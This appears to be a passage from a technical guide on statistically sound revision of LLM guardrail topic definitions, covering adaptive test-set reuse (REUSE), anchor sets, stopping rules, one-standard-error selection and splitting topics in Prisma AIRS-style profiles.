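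5. It tells the editor which candidate it accepted, if any, and nothing else.

The limit comes from an error budget, α, set at 5% for the whole run. An ordinary correction would divide this budget by the number of tests. But candidates in later rounds depend on earlier decisions, which depend on the evaluation data. REUSE therefore counts every sequence of decisions that could have occurred.

Suppose there have been *p* acceptances before round *t*, with *K* candidates in each round. The acceptances could have fallen in (*t* − 1 choose *p*) combinations of rounds, and each could have gone to any of *K* candidates. For any one of these histories, the next candidates are fixed without reference to the evaluation data, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE gives each possible comparison this share of the budget:

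share = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × (*t* − 1 choose *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)]

The first two factors divide the budget over all rounds and all possible numbers of acceptances, and the other two divide it over the histories and the current candidates. By default, half of each share goes to the sign test and half to a lower limit on the size of the improvement, which REUSE records but does not show to the editor.

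This quickly becomes demanding for a guardrail. The table is for one candidate per round and 880 evaluation prompts, 88 of which are classified differently under the old and new definitions.

| Point in the run | Limit for the sign test | Required split of the 88 | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.006 | 57 to 31 | 3.0 points |
| Round 10, after 2 acceptances | 0.0000005 | 67 to 21 | 5.2 points |
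| Round 20, after 3 acceptances | 0.000000003 | 71 to 17 | 6.1 points |

A single test at the usual 5% level would accept a split of 53 to 35, a gain of 2 points. With 200 prompts and 20 disagreements, even a split of 20 to 0 would fail in round 10. The required gain rises during the run, while the achievable gains usually shrink. REUSE would therefore reject most late revisions, including useful ones.

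Some of this strictness may be avoidable. Feng and colleagues developed corrections that account for the similarity between successive versions of a model. These approved a substantially larger number of beneficial changes than earlier methods did, while still controlling the rate of bad approvals. Guardrail definitions that differ by one phrase are also very similar, but nobody appears to have tried such a correction on them.

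### What REUSE achieved in its experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on tabular classification. The task was to use measurements such as elevation and slope to predict whether a patch of forest had one particular type of tree cover. In each round, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a program that trains a classifier. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused 2,000 evaluation examples. The researchers ran every method with 30 random seeds and used 50,000 separate examples to measure the real effect of each accepted change.

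An acceptance counted as false if the change did not improve results on the 50,000 examples. The PACE-style method is a simplified version of the one in *PACE* (2026), which proposes statistical tests for deciding whether to accept edits to an agent's prompt.

| Method | Final real gain (points) | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best candidate | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
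| PACE-style, 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Budget divided equally over all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

Picking the best candidate led to 75 false acceptances out of 390, or 19%, but it produced as good a classifier as REUSE. The worst false acceptance lowered performance by 0.89 points, and real improvements in other rounds more than made up for such losses. The evaluation set overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points. Picking the best candidate was good enough here for a team that cares only about the final classifier. REUSE mainly offers a reliable record of which changes helped, and that record matters more if each change is deployed.

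These results may not carry over to guardrails. Most evaluation files for definitions have far fewer than 2,000 examples, so chance affects the scores more. The editor in this experiment also chose from a fixed set of settings and could not write a rule to fit a single example.

Much of REUSE's success also came from using the evaluation set rarely. It first tried changes on a development set of 20,000 examples, ten times the size of the evaluation set, and submitted only the promising ones for evaluation. In a check with ten new seeds, it used the evaluation set about four times in 200 rounds. When Sun and colleagues made it use the set in every round, it still accepted no harmful changes, but it accepted only 30 changes in 30 runs.

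The final test was still useful when the development set was weak. In another experiment, the researchers cut that set to 500 examples, loosened the first filter, and used 10,000 evaluation examples. REUSE rejected all nine submitted changes that brought no improvement, while a version that accepted every submission made six false acceptances in ten runs.

### What the editor gives up

An editor who sees only "accept" or "reject" can't see which examples the classifier got wrong. If a new definition is rejected because it makes the guardrail block fraud victims, the editor won't know that was the reason. A rejected definition may even be better than the old one, but by too little for the test to confirm.

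The errors that guide revisions must come from a separate development set, which for a guardrail is the tuning set. The team then uses the reused held-out set only to check revisions that look promising, and can take the final figure from a sealed set. A team with 300 labelled prompts must divide them among the three sets, which makes the estimate from each set less precise.

As with hidden scores, a program outside the agent's control has to run the test, and it must pass on only the decision.

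### Changing the test prompts in every round

Another way to avoid overfitting to a test set is to keep changing it. From the second round on, Daystrom, an earlier tool from the developer of Prisma AIRS CLI, mixed carried-over failures and regression tests with new prompts from its language model. The model gave extra weight to categories that had produced many errors.

New prompts make the test harder to memorise, and giving more weight to the kinds of prompts the guardrail tends to miss exposes weaknesses faster. An editor can learn more from 30 indirect requests for forbidden help than from 30 blunt ones that the guardrail already catches. But failures carried over from earlier tests have already influenced the revision, so only the new prompts can serve as held-out data, and only until the editor reads the results.

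The changing mix also means that scores from different rounds can't be compared. Suppose a definition misses 5% of direct requests and 40% of indirect ones, and a revision reduces the miss rate for indirect requests to 30%. If the first round tests the original on 20 violations of each kind, and the second tests the revision on 10 direct and 30 indirect violations, the expected overall miss rate rises from 22.5% to about 24% even though the definition has improved.

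| | TPR on the first mix | TPR on the second mix |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 77.5% | 68.8% |
| Revised definition | 82.5% | 76.3% |

The revision is better on either mix. But a log that records the old definition on the first mix and the revised one on the second shows a fall from 77.5% to 76.3%. Daystrom kept the round with the highest coverage, so if TPR was the lower rate in both rounds, it would have kept the worse definition. An easier mix could make a harmful revision look good. By default, the tool also stopped once coverage reached 90%, which a round with an easy mix could reach by luck.

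Daystrom had an option to keep test prompts from earlier rounds. Prisma AIRS CLI's developer explained in the design notes that if every test is new, a fix might cause false positives that nobody notices, because the prompts that would reveal them appeared only in the previous round. An optional cap kept the newest prompts and dropped the oldest. Keeping earlier prompts catches more regressions, but the test set still changes as it grows.

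### A fixed anchor set

Scores become comparable again if the team runs every version on one fixed group of prompts, called an anchor set. The editor can then work from errors on the changing prompts, while the team measures progress on the anchor set.

Running the old definition on the new prompts also helps, because it splits the change in the log into two parts:

change in score = effect of the revision + effect of the new mix

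In the example, the revision added 7.5 points on the second mix and switching to the new mix subtracted 8.75, for an apparent loss of 1.25 points. This calculation separates the two effects for one pair of rounds, while an anchor set allows comparisons across the whole run.

As with any held-out set, the editor must not see the anchor set. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) ensured this by measuring performance only after all revisions were finished. Its AI agents controlled robots and improved their own programs over 15 rounds. The researchers then scored every saved version on the same 22 tasks, from ten starting positions that the agents had not used in practice. This gave each version 220 comparable trials, and none of the results could influence the revisions.

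If the team needs results during the run, it can apply one of the methods that limit feedback to the anchor set. A small anchor set is risky if the system's behaviour varies. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), an unchanged agent succeeded on 55% of 20 office tasks in one pass and 30% in the next. A classifier's verdicts usually vary less than an agent's work, but scoring the same definition twice is an easy way to check.

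### Replacing a worn-out set

Even an anchor set eventually needs replacing, because its reliability guarantee covers only a limited number of decisions and because traffic changes. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes software that calculates, before testing begins, how many examples the chosen level of reliability requires. The software counts how often developers have used the test set and alerts them when they need a new one. They can then read the old set and use it for development.

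A guardrail team can use each batch of labeled prompts twice, first as held-out data and then for tuning. Once repeated use has made scores on the held-out set unreliable, the team moves those prompts to the tuning set, and the editor can start studying the errors. This suits teams that label a steady flow of traffic.

Each time the team replaces the held-out set, it should score the current definition on both the old and new sets. If the definition gets 92% on the old set and 87% on the new one, the 5-point difference may come from harder prompts, changes in traffic, chance or overfitting to the old set. Scoring the original definition on both sets helps to distinguish these causes. If the original also drops by 5 points, the new set is probably harder. If the original scores the same on both, the current definition's gain over it is 5 points smaller on the new set, and overfitting becomes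 a likely explanation.

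## When to stop revising, and what to do instead

An editor can always suggest another change, so a revision loop needs a rule for when to stop. Most published rules end the loop when the score levels off. *MAPRO* (2025), a method for optimizing the prompts of several cooperating AI agents, gives the general form, which is to stop when none of the last *T* rounds has raised the score by more than a tolerance *ε*.

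### Stopping rules in use

The agent protocol of Prisma AIRS CLI stops after five rejected edits in a row, which in effect sets *T* at five and *ε* at zero. Park and colleagues planned to stop revising PolicyGuard's policy after two successive gains under 1%. *From Tool to Teammate* recommends stopping after two successive gains under 0.02 in Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. According to cdot65's *Metrics & Evaluation*, Daystrom instead stopped at a target of 90% coverage or after 20 iterations, and returned the version with the highest coverage.

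| Rule | Data used | Can it reveal overfitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Five rejections in a row (Prisma AIRS CLI) | A fixed file whose errors the agent reads | No |
| 90% coverage or 20 iterations (Daystrom) | Tests that partly change each round | Hardly, because coverage mixes new prompts with old ones |
| Two gains under 1% (Park and colleagues) | The validation set that guides the edits | No, but a sealed test follows |
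| Two gains under 0.02 (*From Tool to Teammate*) | The labelled conversations that guide the edits | No, but the study added cross-validation |

The cross-validation in *From Tool to Teammate* shows how much such a rule can miss. Three coding agents each revised a prompt for labelling tutoring conversations about ten times. On the 80 conversations that guided the edits, kappa rose from about 0.70 to between 0.91 and 0.93. The agents then repeated the work four times, each time using 60 of the conversations with a different 20 held out. Average held-out kappa was only 0.72 to 0.78, so most of the apparent gain disappeared. These averages are rough, since one agent's four scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.88.

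The study also suggests using its ceiling, the agreement between human labellers, as a stopping point. The two coders had an overall kappa of 0.89. All three agents scored above this on the tuning data, but the best held-out score was 0.11 below it.

### How chance affects the rules

Suppose each revision has a 20% chance of being an improvement that the evaluation set can detect. The chance of five rejections in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the AIRS agent would then stop even though useful edits remained. To reduce that chance below 5%, the agent would have to wait for 14 rejections in a row before stopping.

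Luck can also keep the loop running, because each lucky success resets the count of rejections. If an agent has tested ten definitions and the next five are all equally good, the chance that at least one of the five beats the best score so far is 5/15, or 33%.

PolicyGuard's 1% threshold depends on very few cases. Its validation set had 435 prompts, of which about 250 were violations if the mix matched the rest of the development data. Catching three more violations would then be a gain of more than 1%. An edit that merely changed five of the verdicts on those violations at random would produce a net gain of at least three 19% of the time. The rule also measures only TPR, so an edit that fixes only false positives counts as no progress.

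The longer a revision loop runs, the more likely it is to reach a fixed target by luck. Suppose a definition has a true TPR and TNR of 0.85, and each round tests it on 40 new violations and 40 new harmless prompts. The chance that both measured rates are at least 90% is 7% in any one round, but about 50% for at least one round in ten. If the classifier's true rates cannot reach 90% on a topic, only luck or the iteration limit will end the run.

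Temporary setbacks can end a run too early. In one run reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, an agent shortened its prompt so much that the scoring program could read only 7 of the 80 answers. Kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.60, recovered to 0.84 in the next version, and reached 0.93 two versions later. A rule that stopped after two versions without a new best would have ended the run before kappa reached 0.93.

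Keeping the highest-scoring version protects against deterioration that shows up in the tuning set. In another run by the same agent, kappa fell from 0.93 to 0.91 over three further revisions, and the agent could return to the earlier prompt. But among equally good versions, this method picks the one whose score benefited most from chance, and it doesn't protect against a decline on inputs missing from the tuning set.

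### Choosing among versions that are tied

Held-out scores help only if a revision loop ignores differences too small to trust. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that repaired an agent's instructions for answering questions about long chat histories, accepting a repair if accuracy on 100 held-out questions did not fall. Four of five runs ended 5 to 10 points above their starting accuracy. The fifth recorded a gain of 9 points at its third accepted repair but ended only 1 point up. Of the last two repairs in that run, the first fixed five questions and broke five, and the second fixed seven and broke six.

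Nakajima says that each recorded gain compares a repair with the version just before it. But the gains in the fifth run were 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points, which would add up to 18 points, far more than the final 1 point. They fit better as gains over the starting version. If so, the loop accepted a drop from 9 points to 0 because the result was still no worse than the start.

Nakajima proposes accepting a repair only if it gains at least about 2 points, and stopping once gains no longer exceed the noise, but has not tested either rule. On 100 questions with 13 changed verdicts, one standard error is 3.6 points, so a 2-point minimum would let through many repairs whose gains are due to chance. *SAGE* (2026) is stricter, requiring each edit to an agent's skills to pass a paired significance test and to break no more than a set share of cases.

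Even on a strict test, several versions of a definition may score about the same. Statisticians often choose among such close results with the one-standard-error rule, which is to keep the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) traces the rule to Breiman and colleagues (1984).

*When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (2026) tested a paired version of the rule on 200 simulated datasets, each generated by one of four statistical models. The rule identified the right model in 184 cases, while picking the highest score would have done so in at most 162. The simulation favored the rule because the true model was always among the candidates.

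A team can apply the rule to guardrail definitions as follows:

1. Score every saved version on the same held-out prompts after editing ends.
2. Find the version with the highest coverage.
3. Treat every version within one standard error of it as tied, using the paired formula √(*b* + *c*)/*n*.
4. Choose the earliest or shortest of the tied versions.
5. Score that version and the original once on the sealed test set.

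A larger held-out set leaves fewer versions tied. In the experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the per-item difference in score between two versions of an instruction had a variance of roughly 0.03 to 0.2. That gives a standard error of 2 to 5 percentage points with 80 prompts and 1 to 2 points with 400.

### An example with eight revisions

The numbers in this example are invented. The tuning set has 100 violations and 100 harmless prompts, and the held-out set has 400 of each. TNR is the lower held-out rate for every version, so the comparisons use the 400 harmless prompts. The last two columns compare each version with revision 5, which has the highest held-out coverage.

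| Version | Words | Tuning coverage | Held-out coverage | Prompts on which it differs from revision 5 | Standard errors below revision 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 0.80 | 0.790 | 65 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.850 | 45 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 27 | 0.89 | 0.880 | 35 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 34 | 0.91 | 0.900 | 31 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 45 | 0.92 | 0.905 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 58 | 0.94 | 0.913 | – | – |
| 6 | 74 | 0.95 | 0.910 | 9 | 0.3 |
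| 7 | 90 | 0.96 | 0.898 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 110 | 0.97 | 0.885 | 29 | 2.0 |

The tuning score rises with every revision, so the AIRS agent would have no rejections to count. No gain falls below PolicyGuard's 1% threshold either, so both loops would continue past revision 8. Daystrom's target would stop the loop at revision 3, but only because the score happens to reach 90% there.

Revisions 3, 4 and 6 are tied with revision 5, so the team chooses revision 3, the earliest and shortest. It scores 0.89 on the sealed set, against 0.79 for the original, and the team reports those figures. If revision 3 had done badly there, trying revision 5 on the same prompts would have turned the sealed set into another held-out set.

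Two versions can tie even when one is better. Revision 5 may really be a point better, and for a guardrail against serious harm a team might accept 24 extra words for that point. The team could also label more prompts to check whether the difference is real.

Ullah and colleagues offer an alternative for teams with too few labels. They argue that small validation sets do not reliably show when to stop, so their method stops when the proposed corrections become repetitive or when few tasks support each one. A guardrail editor could similarly stop when every remaining error is the only one of its kind. This cannot measure overfitting, but it ends revision around the point where each edit starts to fix only a single prompt.

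### Matching the remedy to the remaining errors

When the AIRS agent stops, it reports the remaining errors and recommends adding topics, adding test prompts or accepting the current definition. Other remedies are possible, depending on the errors:

| Remaining errors | Remedy |
|---|---|
| One or two examples of each type | Collect more labelled cases |
| The verdict is right and the label is wrong | Correct the label |
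| Competent labellers disagree | Settle the policy |
| One definition covers several distinct subjects | Split it |
| One error rate is high and the other low | Move the threshold |
| The text is clear but the classifier doesn't follow it | Change the classifier |
| The errors appeared after a particular edit | Delete the clause |

In *From Tool to Teammate*, 38% of the remaining disagreements involved ambiguous conversations that the human coders had also disagreed on. Another 22% involved students whose intentions changed partway through. One label per conversation can't record that change, so the remedy is to label each turn. Only 13% involved rare patterns, for which more examples might help.

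A team that checks labels only where the classifier seems wrong will inflate the classifier's score. Suppose a classifier gets 76 of 80 prompts right according to the labels, but four of the labels are wrong. Two make correct verdicts look like errors, and two make errors look correct. Correcting only the first two raises the score to 78, while correcting all four leaves it at 76. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents in production, reviewers avoid this by judging a sample of agreements as well as the disagreements.

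**Policy.** The tutoring study found that its human coders had been following an unwritten rule of treating "I don't know" as a sign that a student was still engaged. Adding this rule to the prompt raised kappa for that category from 0.64 to 0.73 on the tuning data. *CoPE* (2025) looked for unclear wording by having a language model reword a policy without changing its meaning, labelling content under both versions, and reviewing only the mismatches. Some mismatches may come from the labelling model's sensitivity to wording, so a person still has to judge them.

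Automated revision cannot make these decisions for the organisation. In its description of Policy Studio, Cisco says that prompt optimizers can match or beat human editors when the target behaviour is settled, but that a new guardrail does not start from a settled policy.

A team can sometimes improve a classifier by changing its confidence threshold instead of its definition. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* describes a check that has a written description of acceptable topics and a separate confidence threshold, set at 0.7 in the example. Suppose such a check has a TPR of 0.97 and a TNR of 0.85. Raising the threshold might change these to 0.93 and 0.92, which would raise coverage by 7 points. The team should choose the threshold on the tuning set, as with any other revision.

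**Classifier.** More detailed instructions may change few verdicts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models that process text and images applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Changing the level of detail in the instructions left 95% to 96% of each model's decisions the same. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules from the same policy. By contrast, PolicyGuard's true positive rate varied by 32 points between models given identical text. Rewording also can't fix some of PolicyGuard's misses, because they depended on earlier messages that the classifier never received.

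Instead of adding another rule, a team can try deleting one. An agent in the tutoring study added a rule that requests containing "prove" showed a wish to understand. The classifier then accepted "prove 2+2=4 for me" as a genuine request for help, and kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.71. The agent then removed the rule. To find less obvious cases, a team can remove one clause at a time and keep each deletion that leaves the scores tied. Deletions need testing like any other edit, because they can also cause failures, as when the shortened prompt produced unreadable answers.

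### Splitting a definition into several topics

*Case as Judge* (2026) gives a simple argument for splitting. If a share *p* of the cases in a group are violations, the chance that two random cases have different labels is:

*D* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose half the prompts about fraud come from would-be fraudsters and half from victims, with violation rates of 95% and 5%. For the combined group, *p* and *D* are both 0.5. For each separate group, *D* is 0.095. Separating them makes the labels within each group much more consistent, but the classifier must be able to tell the groups apart.

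In AIRS, an operator splits a subject by adding companion topics to the same security profile. This helps when a single definition can't cover the wanted content. For the Houston Astros chatbot, Prisma AIRS CLI suggests one "allow" topic for Major League Baseball in general and another for Houston, Texas.

These companions would let through much of what the original guardrail was meant to flag. The tutorial's test file gives five examples of prompts to flag, about Houston's weather, the Houston Rockets, the New York Yankees, the Texas Rangers and baseball's revenue sharing, and all five fit a companion topic. The companions make sense only if the operator now wants a chatbot about baseball and Houston, in which case the test file needs new labels before anyone can score the result.

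An "allow" topic may also weaken other protections because, according to scthornton, it takes precedence over any "block" topic it conflicts with. For example, a broad "allow" topic about Houston could let through a question about how to forge a Houston parking permit, even if the fraud topic would have blocked that question.

Adding "block" topics can block more harmless prompts, because a match with any one topic blocks the prompt. Palo Alto Networks allows up to 20 custom topics per profile. If each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, together they would block 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

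Operators need to test the whole profile after adding a topic. cdot65's *Profile Audits* describes a Daystrom command that did this and listed conflicts, meaning prompts that one topic missed and another wrongly caught. By default, it generated at most 20 prompts per topic. If ten of those are harmless, a topic that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless prompts has a 60% chance of blocking none of them, so the test would miss the problem.

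### When to start revising again

New attacks and changes of policy are good reasons to reopen a finished definition. *Persona Guardrail* describes a process for doing this, in which warning signs from production start an investigation but never change the policy automatically. The team splits the examples before anyone drafts a revision and keeps variants from the same attack campaign in the same split. It also caps the number of examples from each source so that one attacker can't dominate the sample. Whoever proposes a revision cannot change the labels or approve the proposal.

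If the policy has changed, the old score is for a different task. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this with images whose correct verdict changes from one policy to another. A guardrail that scored 0.92 under last year's rules needs a new score on prompts relabelled under the new rules. That score is the baseline for the next revision, and any count of rejected edits restarts from zero.

The cases whose labels changed also need a separate score. If a bank relabels 12 of 400 harmless questions as violations, a definition that still allows all 12 may lose only a few points of TPR on a large file, even though it gets every relabeled case wrong.
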